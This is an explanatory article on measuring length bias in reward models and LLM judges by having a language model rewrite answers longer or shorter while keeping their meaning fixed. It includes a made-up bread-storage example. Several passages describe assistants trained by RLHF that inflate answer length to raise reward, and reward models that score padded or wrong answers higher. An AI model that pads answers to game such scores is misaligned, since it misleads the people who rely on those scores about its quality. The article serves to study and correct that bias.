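# Rewriting answers with language models to separate quality from length in preference data

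## Why answer length and answer quality are hard to tell apart

Developers train chat assistants on judgements of which of two answers is better. These judgements tend to favour the longer answer, sometimes because it contains more useful material and sometimes only because it is longer. One way to find out which reason applies is to have a second language model rewrite an answer at a different length while keeping its meaning the same.

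Preference data consists of prompts with two answers each, one marked chosen and the other rejected. These labels can come from people, from votes on a website or from a program. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses one dataset of each kind. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as chosen. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies written by a language model, which was told, for example, to be unhelpful when writing the rejected replies.

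A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give an answer a single score. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B to the same prompt, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The probability that an answer wins depends only on the gap between the two scores. If answer A scores 2.3 and answer B scores 1.3, the gap is 1.0 and A wins with probability 0.73. If someone pads B with filler and its score rises to 2.8, the gap becomes −0.5 and A's probability falls to 0.38, although B contains nothing new.

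Training adjusts the reward model so that the chosen answers in the dataset receive high probabilities, regardless of why they were chosen. The model can therefore fit the data better by using any feature that is more common among chosen answers and easy to detect in the text, such as length. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers then train the assistant to write answers that score highly, so faults in the scores carry over into the assistant's behaviour.

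An LLM judge is a language model that does a similar job by directly choosing the better of two answers, without a score. In the benchmark AlpacaEval, described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), an assistant answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The assistant's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer.

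A reward model or judge has a length bias when it prefers longer (or shorter) answers and their content does not justify that preference. This bias is hard to identify mainly because the content often does justify preferring them.

### Longer answers are often better answers

Careful legal answers tend to be longer because they cover edge cases. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. They set the level by asking for more or less analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. Length was not among these criteria, but the answer of higher intended quality was still longer in 99.3% of the comparisons that practising lawyers judged. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones.

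A model trained on such data can learn to treat length as a sign of thoroughness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) suggests this as a source of length bias and illustrates the bias with two answers about the benefits of exercise. The short one names better heart health, stronger muscles and less stress in one plain sentence. The long one, written to show empty verbosity, makes the same three points in heavy prose but also adds some content by mentioning jogging, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and the hormone cortisol.

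Annotation schemes do not always separate length from quality either. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human preferences, annotators should rate verbosity relative to what the prompt calls for, so a bare "yes" is succinct and a "yes" with an explanation is verbose. An answer counts as verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from rich detail. A high verbosity rating is therefore weak evidence of whether the extra words were worth reading.

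There is also evidence that people give credit for length alone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Confidence is not the same as preference, but being more confident in an answer could plausibly lead people to prefer it. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers in pairwise comparisons were systematically longer, but tended to score worse on the rubric measures that matter for safety.

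### The correlation findings of 2023

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each of three datasets and correlated its scores with length across sets of eight answers to the same prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The preference for longer answers is much weaker in the datasets themselves, where the longer answer is the chosen one in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs.

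A mild preference for longer answers in the data becomes a strong one in the reward model partly because some pairs are easier to learn than others. On most pairs, the gap between the two answers' scores stayed near zero throughout training. When the gap was large, the model usually scored the longer answer higher, and this was also true among its confident mistakes.

Training an assistant against the WebGPT reward model raised its average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. An assistant trained with a reward based only on length beat the model it started from 56% of the time, compared with 58% for one trained with the learned reward. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the language models judging these comparisons may favour longer answers.

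Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, plotted length against reward for 4,000 answers, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They report a strong correlation but give no coefficient, and they suspect it arose because annotators prefer longer text. The plot cannot confirm this because it does not show whether the longer answers were also better. Singhal and colleagues are more cautious and allow that length may be legitimate to reward.

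### What correlation, balancing and regression leave open

A reward model with no length bias can still produce scores that correlate strongly with length. For example, if a model awards a point for each correct fact, and the longer answers in a dataset contain more correct facts, scores will rise with length even though padding an answer would not raise its score. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *RATE* that the difference in average reward between long and short answers includes the effect of everything else that differs between the two groups, and that more data does not solve this problem.

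Statistical controls reduce this problem but don't remove it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of language models that judge medical answers, compares answers to the same question under the same judge and controls for the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position in the list. On one of its two tasks, doubling an answer's length was still associated with a rank 1.31 places better. But an answer twice as long may well say more, so the better rank may partly reflect content rather than length.

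Another approach is to balance the data by length. Singhal and colleagues sorted pairs by the difference in length between the two answers and dropped pairs until the differences were symmetric. For example, they kept as many pairs in which the chosen answer was 20 tokens longer as pairs in which it was 20 tokens shorter. They then trained new reward models on the remaining pairs.

| Dataset | Accuracy before balancing | Accuracy after | Reward–length correlation before | Correlation after |
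|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation, but accuracy fell close to the 50% that guessing would score. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. The WebGPT result could mean that the original reward model had learned little except length, or that balancing removed many pairs in which the longer answer was preferred for its quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites later experiments in which balancing more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer, which gives the second explanation some support. Even after balancing, the two answers in every pair differ in content, so no comparison in the dataset isolates length.

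Regression tries to subtract the effect of length afterwards. Dubois and colleagues model the probability that assistant m beats baseline b on AlpacaEval as

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\text{model} + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \text{instruction}\right)$$

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, Δ is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the regression weight on length. The other two terms represent the general strength of the two models and the difficulty of the instruction. After fitting the formula to the judge's decisions, they set the length term to zero to get the predicted win rate for answers of equal length.

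The length correction works well for fixing a leaderboard. Before the correction, telling one GPT-4 model to be concise or verbose moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. Afterward, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

But the corrected figure is a prediction about answers that nobody wrote, and it can be badly wrong. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted 25.9% at equal length, and adding a penalty on the length term lowered the prediction only to 12.2%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) traces this kind of error to a failure of positivity,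 roughly the condition that the data must contain enough answers at the lengths being compared, which AlpacaEval does not check.

An experiment that changes length directly comes closer to separating its effect from that of quality. Yang and colleagues took pairs that their lawyers had already judged, kept the excellent answer, and had the model write a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent one. Over 300 repeated judgements by 12 lawyers, the excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length shifts the win rate by half of that drop, or 13.3 points, in each direction. That is about two thirds of the 20.3 points by which the excellent answers originally exceeded chance. Yang and colleagues decline to call this length bias. The new version differed in text as well as length, and a longer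 legal analysis may contain more useful analysis.

What would settle the matter is the same answer at a different length. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, ask how the reward would change if the same content were expressed more concisely. A text that differs from a real answer in one chosen respect and matches it in all others is a counterfactual answer. In the notation of Reber and colleagues, the average effect of length on the reward R is

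$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\right]$$

where X is the prompt, Y(1) the long version of an answer and Y(0) the short version of that same answer. A dataset contains at most one of the two. If a language model can write the other, the effect for that answer is a simple subtraction of scores. The word "if" covers a real assumption, namely that one can separate what an answer says from how long it takes to say it.

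### From edited film reviews to rewritten answers

The idea came to reward models from text classification. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, wanted classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive or negative without relying on irrelevant words. "Horror", for example, predicts a negative review, though a horror film can be good. Earlier researchers had used programs to swap gendered words, such as "he" for "she", to make training data less stereotyped. Swapping words from a list isn't enough to reverse a review's sentiment, so Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to edit reviews by hand. They asked the workers to reverse the sentiment, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes.

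The edits showed how much the classifiers had relied on the wrong words. A neural network of the period, trained on 1,707 original reviews, classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the edited ones. When it was trained on originals and edits together, it classified about 82% of the originals and 92% of the edited reviews correctly. The edited copies kept words like "horror" but reversed the label, so such words no longer predicted the label. This method, called counterfactual data augmentation, adds rewritten examples to training data so that a model stops relying on a misleading cue. BERT, a stronger pretrained model, had less room to improve because it classified 82.2% of edited reviews correctly even without training on the edits. Kaushik and colleagues also trained BERT to tell edited reviews from originals, and it succeeded 77.3% of the time, so even careful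 human editing had left an artefact, a trace of how the text was produced.

The crowd workers changed only what should matter. A test for length bias needs the opposite edit, one that changes the length, which should not matter, and keeps the meaning. By 2025 researchers were using language models instead of crowd workers to make such edits for work on reward models. Reber and colleagues and Bharadwaj and colleagues used the edits to measure what reward models respond to, and Kim and colleagues also used them to train reward models. *DynaCF* (2026) likewise uses variants of the chosen answer that keep its content but neutralise its formatting, tone or verbosity.

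Using a language model instead of human workers made rewriting cheaper. Kaushik and colleagues paid workers $0.65 for each revised review, which took about five minutes. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice for roughly $60, about a tenth of a cent per rewrite. In one test, they added typos to some of the reviews before the rewriting. GPT-4o corrected these too, although it was told to change only the feature under study, and the reward model tended to score the corrected text higher.

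## Choosing which answers to rewrite and what to hold fixed

A researcher first has to decide which answer in a pair to rewrite, whether to make it longer or shorter, and what to hold fixed. These decisions determine what the researcher can learn from a comparison. For example, a comparison that measures the effect of length may give no information about which answer is better, so the researcher cannot use it to label training data.

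### One pair and its rewrites

In a made-up preference pair, the prompt asks how to keep bread fresh, and an annotator marked the longer answer, A, as chosen and the shorter one, B, as rejected. A′ is a content-fixed rewrite of A, which keeps A's meaning but changes its length.

| Answer | Length | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | About 240 tokens | Great question! Keeping bread fresh is something that a lot of people struggle with, and the good news is that it is easier than you might think. First of all, the best place for a loaf that you plan to eat soon is at room temperature, in a closed bag or a bread bin. A closed bag or bin is a good choice because it slows down the loss of moisture, which helps to stop the loaf from drying out. You might be tempted to put your bread in the fridge, as many people do. However, it is important to note that bread actually goes stale faster in the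 fridge than it does at room temperature, so I would avoid it. If you have more bread than you can eat within about three days, the freezer is your friend. Before you freeze the loaf, take a moment to slice it. That way, you can take out just as many slices as you need, whenever you need them. Finally, there is no need to wait for the slices to thaw, because you can put them in the toaster straight from the freezer. I hope this helps you to enjoy your bread for longer and waste less of it! |
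| B (rejected) | About 80 tokens | Keep it in a closed bag at room temperature. Don't put it in the fridge, where it goes stale faster. Freeze whatever you won't eat within about three days, in slices, and toast them from frozen. If a loaf has gone hard but not mouldy, wet the crust and heat it in a hot oven for about ten minutes to soften it. |
| A′ | About 80 tokens | Keep a loaf that you will eat soon at room temperature in a closed bag or bread bin, which slows moisture loss so that it doesn't dry out. Avoid the fridge, where bread goes stale faster. Freeze what you can't eat within about three days. Slice the loaf first so that you can take out only what you need, and toast the slices from frozen. |

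A makes six claims about storing bread, covering the closed bag or bin, why it helps, the fridge, the freezer, slicing and toasting. A′ keeps all six in a third of the length. B leaves out why the bag helps and why to slice the loaf, but adds a way to revive hard bread. A reasonable reader could prefer either A or B for its content, so we can't tell from the label alone whether length swayed the annotator.

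Two more rewrites complete the set. B′ is a content-fixed rewrite of B, padded with friendly filler and repetition to about 240 tokens. A″ is a length-fixed rewrite of A, which means it keeps the length and changes the content, usually for the worse. Here it recommends the fridge and falsely claims that bread stays soft for longer there. Suppose a reward model gives these answers the scores below.

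| Pair | Scores | What differs | What the comparison can show | Label it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | 2.3 and 1.1 | Length | How much the score depends on length | None, unless readers compare the two versions |
| A′ and B | 1.1 and 1.3 | Content, at about 80 tokens | Whether the model still prefers A's content without the extra length | A′, if the annotator chose A for its content; B, only after a new judgement |
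| A and B′ | 2.3 and 2.8 | Content, at about 240 tokens | Whether the model prefers B's content once B is as long as A | A, if the annotator chose it for its content; B′, only after a new judgement |
| A and A″ | 2.3 and 2.2 | Content, at about 240 tokens | Whether the model notices worse content when length gives no clue | A, provided that A″ really is worse |

This model ranks A above B but reverses the ranking at both matched lengths, so length is the most likely reason for the original ranking. The reversals show only how this model ranks the answers once their lengths match, not that B is better. The model may also be bad at assessing content, since it hardly penalises the false advice in A″.

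A real reward model behaved similarly in an example from *RM-Bench*, a benchmark for reward models (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024). A correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66.

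A label is more likely to stay valid after rewriting if it rests on something anyone can check. For maths and code, Liu and colleagues start with one answer that passes an automatic test and one that fails. GPT-4o then writes three versions of each: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Each correct version is compared with each incorrect one, and the correct answer should win all nine comparisons. In three of them, the incorrect answer is longer or more heavily formatted, so that, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) puts it, the bias points against correctness. Across the whole benchmark, Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model of 2024, got only 46.6% of these hard comparisons right, which is worse than guessing. No such test supports the label on the bread pair, where the annotator may have liked A's reasons, its friendly tone or its length.

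The label that ranks A above A″ also needs checking. Kim and colleagues train reward models to prefer A to A″, but one of their sample rewrites is arguably an improvement. The original answer mentions two Billy Joel albums, *The Stranger* and *River of Dreams*. A length-fixed rewrite correctly names a hit song from each, yet it would count as the worse answer under their labelling scheme.

### Three standards for "the same meaning"

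The loosest standard requires only that the final answer stay the same. For the bread question, "room temperature or the freezer, not the fridge" would pass. The short versions in *RM-Bench* come close to this standard because Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to summarise the detailed ones. In the chat portion of the benchmark, correct answers average 351 tokens in detailed plain text and 40 in the short version, so most of the detail must have been cut. Such summaries can test whether a reward model recognises a correct answer, but they cannot measure length bias, because correct detail may deserve a higher score.

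Semantic equivalence is stricter because it requires the two answers to make exactly the same claims. A′ keeps the six claims about bread but drops A's remark that a lot of people struggle to keep bread fresh, which is strictly speaking also a claim. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which claims count. A sensible rule is to count those that could change what the reader does or believes about the question. Kim and colleagues similarly define fixed content as the same meaning despite differences in tone, redundancy or structure.

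Two answers can make the same claims and still differ in usefulness. A student may need an intermediate step in a proof even though it follows from the line above and so adds no new claim. Someone busy in the kitchen may prefer the shorter version because it is quicker to read. A higher score for the longer version may be fair if the extra words help the reader.

Bharadwaj and colleagues let readers judge usefulness. For each feature they studied, including length, they collected three human votes on each of 100 rewritten pairs and used the majority choice as the target for the reward model. This provides a label for A and A′, but it treats people's preferences as correct even if length sways people too. It also depends on the rewrite changing only the intended feature. Their sample long answer about exercise added claims, and voters could have preferred it for those.

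Semantic equivalence is the best of these standards for measuring the effect of length. Whether that effect is unfair also depends on usefulness.

### Preferring length or preferring information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, object to treating every preference for longer answers as a bias. They argue that length affects a judge mainly because longer answers contain more information. They divide the quality of an answer z to a prompt x, as seen by a judge e, into two parts:

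$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

D is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, but not on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. The estimate of H is conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much the text adds to the prompt.

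To test this, they had GPT-4 answer the same prompts under different instructions and then judge the results against its normal answers. Detailed answers won more than half of the comparisons and concise ones fewer than half. Normal answers repeated three times, which were much longer but contained no new information, also won fewer than half.

The repetition test shows that GPT-4 did not simply reward the longest text. But a triple copy is an obvious defect, so the test does not rule out a preference for subtler padding like that in A. Entropy also cannot distinguish useful detail from useless detail. Hu and colleagues describe a prompt asking whether a tweet was offensive, for which GPT-4 preferred a long-winded answer and people preferred a concise one. The formula adds a probability to an entropy without putting them on a common scale, so it is more useful for sorting influences than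 for calculation.

Their human study supports the objection more directly. People preferred GPT-4's concise answers to the baseline's only 10.8% of the time, but preferred its detailed answers 61.6% of the time. Hu and colleagues also use these figures to criticise the length-controlled win rate of Dubois and colleagues, which was 35.2% for the concise answers. This criticism is weakened by the fact that the length-controlled figure estimates the win rate at equal length. When the reference answers were of similar length, people preferred the concise answers 29.6% of the time, which is much closer to 35.2%.

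A claim-preserving rewrite addresses the objection by removing the difference in information. A and A′ make the same claims about bread, so a preference for information can't explain a higher score for A. The cause must be length or something else about the wording. This holds only if "information" means claims. By an entropy measure, A's varied padding could count as extra information, although a reader learns nothing more about bread from it.

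### Which answer to change, and in which direction

For training, the rejected answer is usually the safer one to rewrite. If A is better than B, padding B should not make it better than A, so A can stay the chosen answer. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) leave the chosen answer alone, add a suspected superficial trait to the rejected one, and keep the pair only if the chosen answer is still better in substance. Bharadwaj and colleagues also mark the rewritten answer as the worse one. But this approach does not check the original label, so if the annotator picked A for its length, A stays the chosen answer over the padded B without good reason.

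Rewriting the chosen answer tests more directly whether it won because of its length, but the rewrite may lose whatever the annotator liked. *DynaCF* rewrites only chosen answers and avoids this problem by not using the rewrites as new preference labels. Instead, it uses them to find pairs in which the reward model's choice depends on surface features, and gives those pairs less weight in training. *DynaCF* acknowledges that this method cannot detect misleading cues in the rejected answer.

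Lengthening and shortening can also give different results. Reber and colleagues define a separate average effect for each. Let τ be the reward for an answer's long version minus the reward for its short version. With W = 1 for answers that were long to begin with and W = 0 for those that were short, the effects are

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}[\tau \mid W = 1]$$

$$\text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}[\tau \mid W = 0]$$

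The ATT is the average reward that long answers would lose if they were short, and the ATU is the average reward that short answers would gain if they were long. In the bread example, shortening A lowers its reward by 1.2 points and lengthening B raises its reward by 1.5. If these were the averages for a dataset in which 30% of answers were long, the overall effect would be 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.41. A developer needs the ATU to check whether an assistant could raise its reward by padding short answers, and the ATT to estimate what a wordy assistant would lose by being concise.

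To explain why a reward model preferred one answer, He and colleagues add the proposed trait to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. They require the addition to raise the score and the removal to lower it. In one of their best results, adding the trait raised the score 65.3% of the time and removing it lowered the score 58.6% of the time, but both happened only 48.4% of the time. About a quarter of the explanations that passed the addition test failed the removal test. These explanations covered many kinds of trait, so the figures are not specific to length.

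The most likely mistake in a length rewrite is to add claims when lengthening an answer or drop them when shortening one. Checking both directions does not protect against this, because the longer version has more information in both cases. The extra information can make the effect of length look larger than it is.

Kim and colleagues started with about 699,000 pairs, kept 225,358 in which the preferred answer was clearly but not extremely longer, and drew 50,000 of those at random for rewriting. This focuses the rewriting on pairs in which a preference for length could have decided the outcome. As a result, the share of biased choices among them does not apply to preference data in general, and the sample cannot be used to detect an unjustified preference for short answers.

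### Rewriting an answer or asking for a new one

Giving a model the original prompt again with an instruction about length is simpler, but the content can then change. Kim and colleagues give the example of adding "Answer in 5 words" to the question "What is an apple?" The instruction changes which facts the model mentions as well as how many words it uses. They suggest including the original answer and asking the model to preserve its core meaning.

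Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of this drift in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. They asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. From the concise to the detailed versions, median length rose from about 506 to 1,905 characters for one model and from about 824 to 2,519 for the other. The score, which is the share of points earned on a checklist physicians wrote for each scenario, rose by 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters. The longer answers therefore probably contained more of what the physicians wanted, and Zhao and colleagues say that the increase combines the effects of length and content. An automated grader awarded the points and may favour long answers, although it agreed well with physicians on a sample of the scenarios.

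Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they asked GPT-4 for new answers within set word ranges. The win rate against GPT-4's usual answers rose from 20.7% at an average of 146 words to 71.2% at 708 words, then fell to 67.0% at 913 words. Their measure of information rose throughout, so these win rates do not isolate the effect of length.

New answers are better suited to matching lengths across different content. Hu and colleagues use them as references, so that a judge can compare an assistant's answer with one of similar length. On the three sets of GPT-4 answers they tested this way, the judge's win rates were within about one percentage point of human raters' win rates.

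### Can content and length vary separately?

Kim and colleagues set out the theory behind content-fixed and length-fixed rewrites in a causal diagram, which in simplified form is

$$X \rightarrow (C, L) \rightarrow T \rightarrow R$$

The prompt X leads to some content C and some length L. Together they shape the text T of the answer, and the reward model gives that text the reward R. Content and length can also influence each other, which is why they are hard to separate in ordinary data. Using the diagram to justify rewriting takes three assumptions:

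1. An answer divides, at least approximately, into content and length, and these affect the reward only through the text.
2. A rewriter can change content or length while preserving the other.
3. If two answers are about equally long, any preference between them reflects the quality of their content.

Answers differ in more than content and length. Reber and colleagues describe an answer as Y(W, Z, ξ), where W is the attribute they want to change, Z covers attributes that rewriting leaves alone, and ξ covers those it may change by accident, which can include spelling, grammar and tone. A rewriter could therefore preserve every claim in A and still change the reward by polishing the prose.

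The sample rewrites also show how hard it is to change length alone. One version of the Billy Joel answer from Kim and colleagues was meant to keep the content fixed, but the rewriter added that his record sales show "enduring popularity and influence". Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change only the length of answers. One short answer listed small size among the advantages of solid-state drives. After GPT-4o lengthened and then shortened it, the answer also said that the drives were ideal for compact devices. These examples do not show how often such additions occur.

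The assumption about answers of equal length matters most for training, because it determines the label. When a reward model prefers A to B but B to A′, Kim and colleagues mark B as the chosen answer in the new pair. They discard the dataset's original labels before this step, so the judgment of content comes from a reward model they have just found to be biased. If A′ lost because the rewriter dropped a claim or made the tone flatter, B gets the label for the wrong reason. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes content and length can be cleanly separated, and suggest adding tone, coherence and factuality to the diagram.

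Even a perfect rewriter could change an answer's length only within limits. A's six claims fit into 80 tokens but not into 20. Code is harder to shorten than prose, and in *RM-Bench* the short versions of correct code answers still average 503 tokens, compared with 628 for the detailed ones. Some prompts also make length part of the task. If a user asks for a 500-word essay, a 150-word version is a worse answer however well it preserves the argument. Kim and colleagues exclude pairs with extreme differences in length, which avoids some impossible rewrites, but this filter doesn't account for how much an answer says per token. A 240-token recipe full of quantities and oven times might not fit into 80 tokens, although the bread answer does.

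## Writing longer and shorter versions with a language model

A researcher sends the rewriter the original prompt, the answer, a target length and instructions about what to preserve. A program counts the words in the draft, and the researcher asks for another if the length is wrong. The instructions need the most care because nearly every way of lengthening or shortening an answer also changes something besides length.

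### Changing the length and keeping the content

Kim and colleagues used five techniques for changing length, plus a sixth option that lets the rewriter combine them. The table shows each of the five techniques applied to a sentence from A′, the short version of the bread answer: "Avoid the fridge, where bread goes stale faster."

| Technique | Longer version | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Filler sentence | One thing is worth keeping in mind here. Avoid the fridge, where bread goes stale faster. | Tone, and the weight given to this advice |
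| Redundant phrase | Avoid the cold fridge, where bread goes stale faster and more quickly. | Fluency |
| Repeated sentence | Avoid the fridge, where bread goes stale faster. In the fridge, it stops being fresh sooner. | Emphasis |
| Paraphrase | The fridge is a place to avoid, because bread that you keep there goes stale faster. | Directness, since an instruction becomes a description |
| Change of format | Place to avoid: the fridge. Reason to avoid it: bread goes stale faster there. | Visible structure |

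The same techniques can also shorten an answer. A opens with "Great question!" and closes with a friendly wish. Deleting both makes the answer shorter but also less friendly, so A′ could score lower than A even if the reward model ignores length.

The sample rewrites from Kim and colleagues have a similar problem. The original answer about Billy Joel begins "You're right", and five of the six rewrites agree more strongly, with phrases such as "absolutely correct" and "spot on". Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges chose the more agreeable of two versions roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A judge that prefers the longer Billy Joel answer may be responding to the stronger agreement.

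Changing the format is the riskiest of the five techniques. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred a more structured version 89.5% of the time, but a longer version only 60.1% of the time. A length experiment should therefore keep the formatting the same, because if a rewriter lengthens an answer by turning it into a list, the effect of the list could easily exceed the effect of length.

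Paraphrasing is safer but may hardly change the length. The sample paraphrase of the Billy Joel answer has 42 words, and the original has 49. Kim and colleagues sort answers into five length bins and treat answers in the same bin as equally long. Both versions probably fall into the second bin, which runs from 41 to 98 tokens, and would therefore count as equally long.

Combining techniques gives the rewriter more freedom to write naturally, but makes it harder to tell which edit changed the score. It's more informative to record the technique behind each rewrite and compare the results. If filler, repetition and redundant phrases all raise the reward by similar amounts, length is a likely cause. If only one does, the cause is probably specific to that technique.

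### Changing the content and keeping the length

For length-fixed rewrites, Kim and colleagues used four techniques and again allowed combinations of them. The table applies each technique to a sentence from A: "If you have more bread than you can eat within about three days, the freezer is your friend." Every version has 18 words, the same as the original.

| Technique | New version | What happens to the content |
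|---|---|---|
| Removing details | If you have more bread than you can eat before it goes off, the freezer is your friend. | The time limit disappears and the advice becomes vaguer |
| Elaboration | If you have spare bread, such as half a baguette or some rolls, the freezer is your friend. | Examples replace the time limit, which some readers may prefer |
| Substituting facts | If you have more bread than you can eat within about three weeks, the freezer is your friend. | The advice becomes wrong |
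| Converting figurative language | If you have more bread than you can eat within about three days, you should freeze the rest. | The advice stays the same in a plainer tone |

Replacing a true statement with a false one is the cleanest of these edits because it makes the answer worse and changes little else. It works best when someone can confirm that the new statement is false.

Converting figurative language shouldn't change the content, so, like elaboration, it doesn't justify labeling the original as better than the rewrite. The sample conversion from Kim and colleagues justifies that label only because it substitutes a fact. It says that Billy Joel has retired from music, although the original describes him as still active.

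Removing details at a fixed length forces the rewriter to replace them with vague wording. In one sample, the album title *The Stranger* became "a different project". The length may also change. In Kim and colleagues' example of this technique, cutting a detail from a sentence about a smartphone shortened the sentence from 25 words to 18. Both versions fall in their shortest length bin, so they count as equal in length even though the second is more than a quarter shorter.

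### What "longer" means in the instruction

Three published instructions for lengthening text show how much the wording matters. In the simplest, Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to "make it longer, but change *nothing* else". They then used the same wording with "shorter" to turn the long version back into a short one, which helps correct for accidental changes by the rewriter.

GPT-4o can't follow the instruction literally, so it has to decide which changes are acceptable. Adding an example may seem like a normal way to lengthen an answer. In the sample pair about the benefits of exercise, the long answer has 41 words and the short one has 10. The long answer adds claims and is also less certain, with "may experience enhanced" instead of "improves". If the reward model gives such an answer a higher score, that shows only the combined effect of the changes GPT-4o makes when asked for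 more text.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to lengthen solutions to school maths problems. They deliberately tied length to explanation, telling the model to add explanation, detail each step and include more context. The new version had to keep the same final answer and be at least two to three times as long.

This method suits Fein and colleagues' question of whether wordiness can make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one. It doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the added explanation may also make a solution deserve a higher or lower score. Four of their five reward models picked the correct solution less often once it was longer, which could be a penalty for length or a reaction to the quality of the added explanation. They checked the solutions for correctness before lengthening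 them, so that check could not catch mistakes the rewriter made while adding detail.

A third instruction comes from research on retrievers, the models that find passages for a search query. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) asked whether retrievers favour model-written passages only because they tend to be shorter than human-written ones. They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, to make each passage slightly longer, for example by 10%, while keeping the original meaning and information.

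Huang and colleagues' instruction comes closest to a rewrite that keeps the content fixed, because "longer" there means more words for the same information. A longer version of B written to their instruction should only restate B's advice, whereas one written to Fein and colleagues' instruction would probably explain why cold makes bread go stale, which B does not. Huang and colleagues' instruction still lets the rewriter change the tone or fix mistakes.

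Researchers should also save the exact instruction with each rewrite. In the appendix of Bharadwaj and colleagues, the instruction for making an answer less structured is the same as the one for making it less flattering. This may be only a printing error, but readers can't tell which instruction produced the data.

### Lost claims and invented claims

Everything a shorter version needs is already in the original, so the main danger is leaving something out. Conditions are especially easy to lose. If A′ began with "Keep bread at room temperature" without limiting this to a loaf the reader will eat soon, it would conflict with the later advice to freeze bread.

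To lengthen an answer, the rewriter can repeat claims, add filler or invent claims, and the first two become harder as the target length grows. B has 62 words and A has 207. To make B as long as A, the rewriter must write about 145 words that add no information, which is 70% of the result. This would be hard to do without sounding absurd or adding a new fact.

Even simple repetition can change an answer's meaning. He and colleagues illustrate padding with an answer about a model whose accuracy was 68% before an update: "You can expect around 70% accuracy". The padded version repeats the point in a second sentence, growing from 6 words to 24. But the new sentence uses the word "remain", which could suggest that the accuracy was already about 70%.

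Large expansions are therefore riskier than large cuts to a padded answer. If a researcher needs A and B to be equally long, the simplest option is to shorten A. Another is to rewrite both to about 113 words, which shortens A and lengthens B by the same factor of 1.8. B then needs only about 51 extra words, and both texts have passed through the rewriter. However, comparing either rewrite with an untouched original would bring back the difference in authorship.

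### Finding the words to edit first

A rewriter may make fewer unwanted changes if it knows which words to edit. He and colleagues tested this idea on the rewrites that they use to check explanations of a reward model's scores, which add a trait to one answer or remove it from the other. Their evidence-guided method has two stages:

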